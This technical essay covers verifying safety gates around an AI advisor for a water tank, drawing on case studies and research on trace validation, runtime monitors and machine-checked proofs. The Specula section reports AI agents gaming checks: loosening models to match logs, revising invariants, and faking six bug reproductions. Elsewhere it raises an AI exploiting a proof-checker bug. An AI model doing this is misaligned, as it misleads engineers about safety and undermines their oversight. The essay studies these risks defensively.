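Taum Sauk is a power plant in Missouri that pumps water up to a hilltop reservoir and generates electricity by letting it run back down. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled the reservoir. Water poured over the wall and washed away part of the embankment. The reservoir emptied within 25 minutes, and the flood destroyed the home of a state park's superintendent. Nobody had model-checked the controller, but the *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) from FERC, the US regulator of hydroelectric dams, describes faults that would have invalidated a safety proof in several ways.

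One reason is that the verified property can rely on an outdated measurement. The top of the reservoir wall was at an elevation of 1,599 feet when the plant was built, but the embankment later settled, and a survey after the failure put the lowest section at 1,596.99 feet. An engineer who worked from the original drawings could have proved that the water never rose above 1,598 feet, and the reservoir would still have overflowed.

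A proof would also have had to assume, falsely, that the water-level sensors stayed at a known height. The control program normally stopped the pumps by using pressure sensors deep in the water. Pressure gives the depth of water above a sensor, so the program needed the sensors' height to work out the level. The sensors hung in a plastic pipe that came loose and bowed sideways, which lifted them and made every reading too low. In October 2005 the operator, AmerenUE, discovered this and lowered the reading at which the last pump would stop from 1,596 to 1,594 feet, which allowed for an error of 2 feet. On the night of the failure, the sensors read 1,593.72 feet when the true level was about 1,597.7, an error of about 4 feet.

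The hardware also differed from the code. Two backup probes were supposed to trigger an emergency stop when water touched them. According to comments in the code, they were at 1,596.5 and 1,596.7 feet, just below the top of the wall's lowest section. They actually hung at about 1,597.4 and 1,597.66 feet, so the reservoir would overflow before water reached either one.

Finally, the code no longer matched its design. Originally, either probe could stop the pumps. After some false alarms, someone changed the program so that both probes had to stay wet for 60 seconds. Water reached the lower probe on the night of the failure, but the program never triggered an emergency stop. A misspelled variable name had also disconnected one of the two pumps from the probes, though that pump had already stopped. FERC found no formal process for controlling or testing changes to the program. If engineers had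 verified the original logic, their proof would still have been valid, but it would not have applied to the program the plant was running.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

In another case, engineers checked a model and found the same kind of error that later stopped the system. The Remote Agent, an AI controller that NASA tested on the spacecraft Deep Space 1, planned the spacecraft's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) describes how a NASA team used the SPIN model checker in 1997 on part of the program that executed the plans. The team reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model and found five errors.

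One error was in a task that slept until something changed. The task checked for new events before going to sleep, but it missed any event that arrived between the check and the sleep. The team suggested preventing any interruption between the two steps.

The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. By the next morning it was stuck, with two tasks each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same mistake in a different part of the program, which programmers had written after the 1997 analysis. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed the mistake because it caused a failure only with very specific timing. The spacecraft was unharmed, and its designers had provided a single command to switch the Remote Agent off.

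Verification may have missed errors even in the part that the team checked. Havelund and colleagues explain that the team simplified the code informally, without proving that the model kept all the code's errors.

### Numbers that wrap around

In TLA+, a whole number can be as large as necessary. A processor stores it in a fixed number of bits. With 16 bits, a signed number can range from −32,768 to 32,767, and a larger result normally *wraps around* to the negative end, so that 32,767 + 1 gives −32,768. (The C language doesn't guarantee even this, so a compiler may produce something else.)

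Suppose the tank is 10 units deep and its sensor produces a 10-bit reading `x`, from 0 when the tank is empty to 1,023 when it is full. The gate's code converts the reading to a percentage and trips at 70 per cent, slightly earlier than the gate in the model:

```
percent = x * 100 / 1023;
if (percent >= 70) trip();
```

On a processor with 16-bit integers, this works up to a reading of 327, where the product is 32,700. At 328 the product should be 32,800, but it wraps to −32,736. The next table shows the tank filling at 2 units per cycle with no demand.

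| Level | Reading | Correct product | Stored product | Computed percentage | Correct percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 205 | 20,500 | 20,500 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 409 | 40,900 | −24,636 | −24 | 39 |
| 6 | 614 | 61,400 | −4,136 | −4 | 60 |
| 8 | 818 | 81,800 | 16,264 | 15 | 79 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 102,300 | −28,772 | −28 | 100 |

No stored product can exceed 32,767, so the computed percentage never exceeds 32, the gate never trips, and the tank overflows. A gate that treated negative percentages as a sensor fault would stop this run at level 4. But after a restart with 8 units in the tank, that gate would compute a plausible 15 per cent and accept a suggestion of 2.

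An engineer can add the wrapping to the model:

```
Wrap(n)    == ((n + 32768) % 65536) - 32768
Percent(x) == Wrap(x * 100) \div 1023
```

TLC would then find that `Percent(x)` is below 70 for readings of 717 and above, where the gate should trip. This version of the model still differs slightly from the code, because TLA+ rounds a division down and C rounds it towards zero. At level 4, the model gives −25 and the processor −24. The difference is harmless here but could matter for a limit near zero. The code is easy to repair by storing the product in 32 bits or by testing `x >= 717` without any conversion.

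### The ESBMC-Arduino study

In *ESBMC-Arduino* (July 2026), Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior looked for such errors in programs for low-cost programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that run industrial equipment. Verifiers for PLC programs usually assume that integers have unlimited size, or a convenient size such as 32 bits, and that inputs can take any value. But many of these PLCs have 16-bit integers and 10-bit sensor readings. In the study's main example, an alarm should sound when a tank is 80 per cent full. The verifier proved that it does with 32-bit integers. With 16-bit integers, it found a counterexample in which the sensor reads 898 and the tank is 88 per cent full, but the program computes 23 per cent and the alarm stays silent.

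Setting the verifier to check for overflow at 16 bits is an obvious remedy, but it can produce false alarms unless the input ranges are also limited. Dantas and colleagues tried this check on 123 real programs written by other people. The verifier reported an overflow in 54 of them, all of which they judged to be false alarms. A typical report concerned the expression `IN1 - 5`, which overflows if `IN1` is −32,764, a value outside the range of a 10-bit sensor. The same 54 programs also failed the check at 32 bits, so the word width was not the cause. When Dantas and colleagues limited each integer input to the range 0 to 1,023, all 54 reports disappeared.

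| Check at 16 bits | Safe | Unknown | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs unrestricted | 32 | 37 | 54 |
| Inputs from 0 to 1,023 | 32 | 91 | 0 |

The verifier's result for the 54 programs changed to "unknown", so it did not prove them safe. Most of them contain reusable parts with internal memory, which its proof method could not handle. A second verifier, CBMC, checked C code generated from the programs. It reproduced all 54 reports, and found none when the inputs were limited to realistic ranges, but it examined only runs of limited length.

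Since the real programs contained no true defect, Dantas and colleagues also wrote a controlled set of 20 cases that scale a reading or add up readings, with a faulty and a correct version of each calculation. They checked each version with idealised integers and for four boards. The faulty versions passed with idealised integers and on the 32-bit board, but failed on all three 16-bit boards. The correct versions passed every check. On the 16-bit boards, multiplying a 10-bit reading by 32 is safe, because the largest product is 32,736. Multiplying it by 33 or more can overflow, and so can squaring a reading or adding up many of them.

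Such arithmetic was rare in the available programs. None of the 341 PLC programs in a separate library multiplied by a constant of three or more digits. Most of the public code consists of on-off logic and timers, so plants that process many analogue measurements may have the problem more often.

The study's weak point is its assumption that every integer input lies between 0 and 1,023. The prototype applies this range even to the inputs of reusable blocks, which may receive values calculated elsewhere in the program. If such a value can be negative, the model leaves out runs that can occur in practice, and verification could miss an overflow. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong range would make the result unsound. They also tested no hardware, so they are assuming that the boards behave as the model predicts.

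### Where bugs occur in verified software

The best-known study of bugs in verified software is from 2017 and concerns distributed systems, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes whose code had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs:

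| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer between the verified code and the operating system | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces. |
| Specification | 2 | An assertion was true in every case, so it tested nothing. |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover crashed. |

Fonseca and colleagues searched three verified prototypes for more than eight months and found no errors in the protocols themselves, the complicated rules by which the servers agree. In a single year, 12 protocol bugs were reported in four widely used systems without proofs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly, since the systems differ greatly in size and use, and they are cautious about generalising from three prototypes.

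The other specification bug was that one system's specification did not require a request to take effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the system so that it no longer discarded duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. The same omission would matter for the tank if its pump took commands such as "add 2 units" instead of a rate, because a command delivered twice would add 4 units.

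Later work mostly confirms the pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the bugs found in a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. None was in the verified parts, and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the processor's instructions. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent ran 105 million automated tests on a file-compression program verified in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found a crash in an unverified part that reads file headers and a serious memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. The runtime adds 24 to a requested size, and for a size near the 64-bit limit the sum wraps around to a tiny number, the same kind of error as the tank's percentage error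 on a smaller processor.

Results from cryptographic software are less reassuring. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026), a developer of two verified libraries, reports that bugs have repeatedly appeared in the code around the verified components, while large verified components have stayed free of them. In nine years his team twice found errors in the specifications of one library, HACL*. He wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of the other, libcrux. However, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which first appeared earlier that month and was later expanded, describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, as the earlier studies would suggest, but four were in the formally verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof about how data is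 stored.

None of these studies covers a control system, but a controller has the same kind of boundary. The tank's proof covers the gate's decision but not the code that reads the sensor, interprets the advisor's message and sends the command to the pump. The studies suggest looking in that code first. The specification is nearly as suspect. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024), engineers who compared a specification with running software found safety violations that existed only in the specification, and bugs in the software that checking the specification could not reveal.

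Sometimes the theorem is false despite its proof. EPaxos, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, was published with a TLA+ specification and a hand-written safety proof, but *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) reports that it had a safety bug that went unnoticed for several years. Machine-checked proofs are much more reliable, but they depend on the checker being correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean displayed as correct because of a bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. Such a bug is unlikely to validate a wrong proof by accident, but an AI writing a proof under pressure to succeed might find and exploit it.

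### Faults shared by the gate and the advisor

A *common-cause failure* is a single event that disables several parts at once. It can make a system with a gate much less safe than one would estimate from the parts' separate failure rates. Suppose the advisor gives dangerous advice on one day in 100, and the gate fails to block dangerous advice on one day in 1,000. If these failures are independent, they coincide on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years.

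Suppose the advisor and the gate use the same level sensor, and on one day in 2,000 it sticks at a low reading. The advisor suggests adding water because the tank looks nearly empty, and the gate accepts the suggestion for the same reason. The tank overflows about once every five and a half years, although both work correctly.

The safety proof depends on the gate's reading being correct, whether or not the advisor uses the same sensor. But an advisor with a separate, working sensor would probably stop asking for water as the tank filled. If the gate and the advisor share a sensor, a single fault in it both removes the gate's protection and causes the bad advice.

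Adding sensors helps only if they can fail separately. Taum Sauk had three pressure sensors, and its program originally averaged their readings, but all three hung in the same pipe and moved together when it moved. An engineer who modelled two level sensors and assumed that at most one would fail at a time could prove that a gate using the higher reading prevents an overflow. That assumption is false if both sensors hang in one pipe.

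The way a program combines sensors also matters. Suppose two backup probes each fail independently on 1 per cent of the occasions when they are needed. If either probe can stop the pump, the protection fails only when both probes do, once in 10,000 occasions. If both must be wet to stop the pump, as in Taum Sauk's modified program, the protection fails when either probe does, about once in 50 occasions. The program was modified this way because requiring both probes gives fewer false alarms. Neither arrangement helps if both probes are too high.

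A stopped clock can cause similar trouble. Suppose the gate and the advisor's computer share a clock, and the gate finds a suggestion's age by subtracting its timestamp from the current time. If the clock stops, even old suggestions seem new. The water-level test would still prevent the tank from overflowing as long as the gate keeps running. But if the clock also starts each of the gate's cycles, the gate stops too, and the pump stays at its last rate. A timer that shuts off the pump when the gate stops sending signals therefore needs its own clock.

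Loss of power is safe only if each part fails into a safe state. If the gate loses power while the pump has a separate supply, the pump should stop, so it must be wired to run only while it receives a continuous signal from the gate. Loss of power in a sensor is harder to detect, because a reading of 0 looks like an empty tank. Many industrial sensors therefore signal the lowest measurement with a current of 4 milliamps, so that the controller can recognise 0 milliamps as a fault.

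Software can also be a common cause. If the advisor and the gate use the same faulty routine to convert the sensor's reading, both calculate that a tank holding 8 units is 15 per cent full. Converting a second sensor's reading with that routine would give the same wrong result.

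## Checking the running code against the model

The gap between the model and the code is easier to examine than the other gaps between a verified model and a working plant, because engineers can read the code, run it and record what it does. They have four main methods, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Trace validation | The model permits a recorded run, as far as the log describes it. | All other runs |
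| Replaying model runs in the code | The code follows the model in the chosen runs. | Other runs, and anything the code does that the model omits |
| Monitor derived from the specification | Every step so far in operation has matched the model. | That the next step will match, and that the sensors are right |
| Proof about the code | Every run of the code has the stated property. | That the property is the right one, and that the hardware behaves as assumed |

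### A log of the tank

*Trace validation* tests whether the model permits a recorded run of the code. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) explains how to do this with TLC.

The engineer starts by *instrumenting* the code, which means adding instructions that write a line to a log whenever the program completes a step of the model. Each line can name the step and give the new values of the variables it changed. Suppose the tank's programmer typed `level <= 8` instead of `level <= 7`. In a test, the advisor suggests 2 in every cycle and nobody draws water. After four cycles the tank holds 8 units, and in the fifth the gate accepts another 2. The last three lines of the log are:

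```
12  {"event": "Plant",   "level": 8}
13  {"event": "Advisor", "advice": 2}
14  {"event": "Gate",    "pump": 2}
```

Next, the engineer writes a version of the model that has to follow the log. A new variable, `line`, starts at 1, and each action gets some extra conditions. For the gate, they look like this, where `Len(Log)` is the number of lines in the log:

```
TraceGate ==
  /\ line <= Len(Log)
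  /\ Log[line].event = "Gate"
  /\ pump' = Log[line].pump
  /\ Gate
  /\ line' = line + 1
```

Finally, TLC searches this model for a run that reaches the end of the log. It evaluates the conditions from top to bottom, so it takes the new pump rate from the log and then checks whether `Gate` allows it. The first 13 lines match. At line 14 the level is 8, so `Gate` requires a pump rate of 0, but the log has 2. No step satisfies both conditions, so the log fails the check.

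The log does not record demand, the age of the advice or the mode, so TLC fills them in. For example, the level rose from 6 to 8 with the pump at 2, so demand in that cycle was 0. A log passes if at least one run of the model matches all of it. When a log fails, TLC cannot print a counterexample, because no single run explains the failure. It can show the longest matching run, which here covers 13 of the 14 lines, and the engineer can step through that run in a debugger.

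The engineer then has to decide whether the code or the model is wrong. Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every system they tried, but only some were bugs. In one bug, a program coordinating a transaction counted "prepared" messages instead of noting who sent them, so it could count a participant's repeated message twice and commit too early. In another system, the model was too strict because it did not let a computer send a message to itself. Often the code and the model just divided the work into steps differently. If the tank's code read new advice and set the pump in one routine, it would perform two steps of the model at once. The routine could write two log lines, or the engineer could tell TLC to treat the two steps as one.

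Checking logs from a physical plant also tests the model of the plant. If rain raises the level from 5 to 6 while the pump is off, no value of demand can explain the change, so TLC rejects the log even though the code is correct. Real readings are rarely whole numbers, so the plant's action needs some tolerance, or TLC would reject every log.

### What a matching log leaves open

The faulty gate differs from the correct one only at a reading of 8. A good advisor might keep the tank half full for months. Every log from those months would match the model, but none would show what the gate does at 8, because the reading never reached it. Engineers therefore need test runs with a bad advisor, such as a program that sends random suggestions. Cirstea and colleagues similarly vary message delays and failures at random to get more informative logs.

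A log with too little detail can also pass when it should fail. Suppose the log of the faulty gate recorded the pump rates but not the levels. TLC could then try a behavior in which customers drew 1 unit in the first cycle. The level in the fifth cycle would be 7 instead of 8, accepting a 2 would be correct, and the log would pass. Cirstea and colleagues give the extreme case of a log that records only the number of steps the program took.

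Detailed logs are also quicker to check. For a transaction with 16 participants, TLC explored 91 states when the log contained every variable and event. When the log contained only event names, TLC's usual breadth-first search did not finish within an hour. A depth-first search, which can stop at the first complete match, finished after exploring about 557,000 states.

A model that permits too much can accept a faulty program's log. If the model's rule for the gate were `pump' \in 0..2`, it would allow any valid rate at any level, and the faulty gate's log would pass even in full detail. A match is therefore weak evidence of safety unless TLC has also checked the same model against the safety properties. In this example, TLC would immediately find a violation of `NoOverflow`.

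It also matters where the code writes each log line. In the drone crashes that Desai and colleagues studied, the fallback controller ran too late, but a log written when the gate decided would have looked correct. Cirstea and colleagues advise logging when a program changes something that other parts can see, such as by sending a message. They state that trace validation gives no formal guarantee, mainly because it depends on these choices.

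Comparing a specification with logs from the running code helps find serious bugs. Engineers working on Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, a system for keeping data consistent and private across several computers, wrote a TLA+ specification from existing code and corrected it by comparing it with logs from their tests. Model checking the corrected specification then revealed violations of important safety properties. The engineers turned the counterexamples into new tests, which confirmed previously unknown bugs in the software.

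### Replaying runs of the model

Replay works in the opposite direction. The model checker produces a run, and a test program forces the code through it, so the engineer can test situations that rarely arise in operation. For the tank, the test program would feed the gate the readings and suggestions from a run that reaches level 8. The faulty code would then set the pump to 2 instead of 0, the value set by the model's gate.

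The gate's decision depends only on the level, the advice and the advice's age. These have at most 200 combinations in the model, so a test program could try them all. It would also have to try several kinds of invalid output, such as words, because the model represents all invalid output with one value.

In *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*, Ouyang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used replay on ZooKeeper, the program that coordinates groups of servers. Their main difficulty was choosing how much detail to include in the specification. The existing specification of the whole system left out much of what happens inside each server, and TLC still could not finish checking it in ten days. But simpler specifications hid bugs. For example, the existing specification treated a server recording its new leader, saving its pending data and replying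 as a single step. The real code does these things one after another, and the server can crash in between.

Ouyang and colleagues solved this by writing specifications of each part of ZooKeeper at several levels of detail. To check one part, they combined its detailed specification with simple specifications of the others. When they examined how servers copy data, for example, they reduced the eight actions for choosing a leader to one. A simplified part has to preserve everything the other parts can observe, so that they behave as they would with the full version. The team found six severe bugs this way, and ZooKeeper's developers have adopted the fixes.

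The tank's `Gate` action could hide a similar bug. Suppose the code reads the advice once to test it and again to send it to the pump. If the advisor replaces a 1 with a 50 between the two reads, the gate sends 50. TLC cannot find this error while `Gate` is a single step. To find it, an engineer would have to split `Gate` into two steps and let the advisor act between them. The other actions could stay as simple as before.

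To compare each specification with the code, Ouyang and colleagues generate random runs of the model for a set time, such as 30 minutes. A coordinating program then makes the real servers perform the same events in the same order. It reports a mismatch if a variable has a different value in the code or if an expected event does not happen within 50 seconds. Ouyang and colleagues call this check "unsound" because the code may do things that the model leaves out. If the tank had a maintenance link that could set the pump directly and the model omitted it, no run of the model would use the link, so no replay would either. A log could reveal the link only if someone used it during the recording.

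### Specula

Writing a detailed specification of existing code used to take experts months. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system in which AI agents do this without human help. The agents read a program's code, documents and bug reports, then write a TLA+ model and the invariants it should satisfy. They instrument the code, check the model against the resulting logs, and use TLC to look for invariant violations. For each violation, they try to write a test that makes the real program fail in the same way.

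Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them previously unknown. Model checking revealed 200, and the agents found the rest while reading and modelling the code. The agents reproduced all 249 in the code. Cheng and colleagues have reported 89 of the bugs to the developers, who have confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Running Specula on a typical system took under four hours and cost $57.

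The structure of the process seems to matter more than access to the tools. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while the same AI model found 2 by itself and 3 with the standard TLA+ tools.

An agent told to make a model match a log can cheat by loosening the model. With the faulty tank log, it could change the 7 in the model to an 8, and the log would pass. Specula guards against this by also checking the repaired model against the invariants. For the tank, TLC would find the five-cycle overflow, so the agent could not keep the change. In a real case, an agent was modelling how a database server handles messages from its leader. To match a log, it let the server overwrite the end of its records without checking for a conflict. The log passed, but TLC found that a delayed message could then erase committed data.

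Such a violation may come from a fault in the model, the code or the invariant. Specula tries to reproduce the violation in the code to find out which. About half of the violations that reached this stage were real bugs, and nearly all the rest came from mistakes in the models or invariants. An engineer who didn't try to reproduce the violations from an AI-written model would therefore get many false alarms.

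This safeguard depends on the invariants being correct. If an agent deleted the freshness test from the tank model to make it match a log with stale advice, only `StaleMeansFallback` would expose the change. Specula's agents also write the invariants and may revise them if they can cite evidence, and they did so for 36 of the 48 systems. For a safety-critical controller, a human should approve the invariants, and agents should not be able to change them.

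The reproductions also need some scrutiny. When Cheng and colleagues ran Specula with a weaker AI model, its agents faked six reproductions by putting the running program into an illegal state. The researchers saw no such cheating with the stronger model used for the main results. Even so, the 68 bugs that developers have confirmed are better evidence than the 160 that nobody has reported to them.

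Specula checked 36 distributed systems and 12 concurrent programs, such as databases and libraries for running several threads at once. None of them controlled a physical process. For the tank, the agents would also need a model of the water and the pump, which they could not derive from the gate's code. They would need a simulator too, since reproducing an overflow in the real tank would cause the accident the gate is meant to prevent.

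### ModelPlex and VeriPhy

Tests and replays happen before a system goes into service, while a monitor checks its actual runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) describes how to derive a monitor from a safety proof. The proof covers both the controller and the plant, and is written in differential dynamic logic, the logic behind NASA's rule for runtime assurance.

In each cycle, the monitor checks whether the model has a run that leads from the previous measurements to the current ones. Doing this from scratch while the system is running would be hard, so ModelPlex simplifies the model in advance through a series of proof steps until only an arithmetic test remains. If the system starts in a state that the proof allows and every cycle passes the test, the safety theorem applies to the real run.

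Mitsch and Platzer's running example is also a water tank. For the tank here, the result would amount to two tests:

```
command = 0 \/ (command \in 1..2 /\ level <= 7)
new_level - level \in (pump - 1)..pump
```

The first test checks a command before it reaches the pump. If the command fails, the fallback controller can act instead, so the faulty gate could do no harm. The second test checks the plant, where the level should rise during a cycle by the pump rate or by one unit less, depending on demand. This test fails if rain raises the level while the pump is off.

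By the time the second test fails, the unexpected change has already happened. ModelPlex can allow for this by having the controller keep a margin for deviations of limited size. If rain can add 1 unit before the monitor notices, the gate has to stop accepting advice above level 6 instead of level 7. The margin doesn't help if the rain continues, because switching off the pump doesn't stop the rain, so the tank would also need a drain.

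The monitor is a program, so it can have bugs. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) removes most of this risk by generating the executable program from the proved model. The program surrounds an untrusted controller, which can be an AI, with ModelPlex's tests and a fallback controller. VeriPhy replaces the exact numbers in the proof with pairs of 32-bit numbers, one slightly too low and one slightly too high. If a command would be safe with one number but not the other, the test fails. Results too large for 32 bits count as infinite, so they cannot wrap around to a small number as the tank's percentage did. CakeML, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, then produces the machine code.

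Bohrer, Tan and colleagues tried the result on ordinary robot hardware. Their theorem covers everything from the physical model to the machine code, but it assumes that the sensors are accurate, the actuators carry out their commands and the processor works correctly. It also no longer applies once the plant fails its test. To use VeriPhy, an engineer first needs to prove that a model with continuous motion is safe, and that proof is usually the hardest part.

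### Proofs about compiled code

VeriPhy produces new code, but most plants already have code, and proving anything about it used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company, working with the startup Theorem, used its AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

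The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, which means feeding it large numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Claude turned those tests into theorems. The proofs cover 239 of the tests and every input smaller than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They total about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

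For the tank, this kind of proof would be most useful for the code that reads the advisor's messages, which the tank model doesn't cover. It could show that no message can crash the gate or overwrite its memory.

A proof that the gate never crashes would not detect the wrong limit, because a gate that accepts advice at level 8 runs perfectly well. But the engineer can put the gate's rule into an assertion:

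```
pump = gate(level, advice, age);
assert(level <= 7 || pump == 0);
```

Here `||` means "or". A proof that this assertion holds for every input would rule out the mistyped limit. A similar assertion about the raw sensor reading would rule out the percentage that wraps around, because the proof covers compiled code and uses the processor's own arithmetic. The assertion concerns a single decision, so showing that a series of such decisions never overflows the tank would still require the model. The proof would also not show that the gate finishes on time. Many small controllers do not use RISC-V, and for those someone would first need a formal model of the right processor.

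*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) connects high-level properties to existing machine code. Google's AI agents proved key security properties of the Signal messaging protocol for its reference implementation, `libsignal`, without changing the code. One is that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The Lean proof checker verifies the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines. Humans still have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and state what the code should do. For the tank, the corresponding theorem would be that the gate's machine code only makes decisions that `Gate` allows. The model's safety result would then apply to the code, as long as the assumptions about the sensor, pump and water hold.

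AI agents have also begun to examine the code of physical controllers. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow that writes specifications and proves theorems in Lean with almost no human labour. The workflow produced more than 1,200 theorems about three programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

Finding bugs this way is easier than showing that none remain. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. If an AI translates a controller into Lean and proves theorems about the translation, the translation may differ from the code, just as a TLA+ model may. Proofs that start from the machine code avoid that problem, but someone still has to check that they prove the right property.

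### Repeating the work after a change

A change to the system can invalidate some of the evidence and leave the rest intact. For the tank, the effects would be roughly these:

| Change | What the engineer has to repeat |
|---|---|
| New AI model, same interface | Nothing in the safety argument |
| New kinds of output from the AI | Model checking with the new outputs; tests or proofs of the code that reads them |
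| New limit on the age of advice | Model checking; tests or proofs of the gate |
| New sensor | The assumptions about its error and delay; model checking; tests or proofs of the conversion code |
| Faster pump | Nearly everything, starting with the gate's limit |
| Rewritten gate code, same behaviour intended | Trace validation, replay and proofs about the code |
| New compiler | Tests and proofs about the executable |

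Replacing the AI model does not require a new safety proof as long as its interface and its isolation from the gate stay the same. If the proof relied on a contract about the AI's outputs, the engineer needs new evidence that the new model satisfies it. The engineer should also measure how often the gate rejects the new model's advice, because a system can be safe and still use little of that advice.

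Changing a timeout can easily break the model. Suppose the engineer raises the age limit from 2 cycles to 3. The variable `age` stops at 3, so the new test `age <= 3` is always true, and the gate in the model never rejects advice as stale. If the engineer also changes the property to refer to an age of 4, it passes vacuously because `age` never reaches 4. The model therefore has to let `age` count up to 4.

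A new sensor may require a different limit in the gate. If its readings arrive one cycle late, the highest safe limit falls from 7 to 5. A new compiler leaves the model and any proof about the source code valid, but it can change the program's behavior where the language doesn't define it, such as when a signed integer overflows in C. A proof about compiled code applies only to the exact file the prover checked, so even a routine library update can require a new proof.

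Engineers are more likely to repeat the checks if doing so takes little effort. Ouyang and colleagues write a detailed specification only for the part of ZooKeeper that has changed and use simple ones for the rest. Microsoft's engineers run trace validation automatically as part of their framework's regular tests. Taum Sauk had no formal process to prompt a new check when someone changed the logic of the backup probes.

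### What DO-333 requires

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as a standard for aircraft software, and its formal methods supplement, DO-333 (2011), lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be *sound*, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it might not. Developers also have to justify every assumption and show that the formal property expresses the original requirement. Developers using TLC would have to explain how it meets the soundness requirement, because it has a very small chance of missing a state.

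A proof about a model applies only to what the model represents, usually the requirements or the design. To extend the proof to the executable program, developers have to show that the source code complies with the design, and then either analyse the executable itself or show that compilation preserves the proved property, which DO-333 calls *property preservation*. They still have to run some tests on the aircraft's own computer, because a proof cannot show that the program works with the real hardware.

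Under these rules, TLC's check of `NoOverflow` would be evidence about the design of the tank's gate, and logs that match the model would count at most as tests. A proof that the source code implements `Gate`, together with a verified compiler, would connect the design to the executable. A proof about the machine code would do the same without relying on the compiler. In either case, the engineers would still have to test the installed controller to find faults such as a level sensor connected to the wrong tank.
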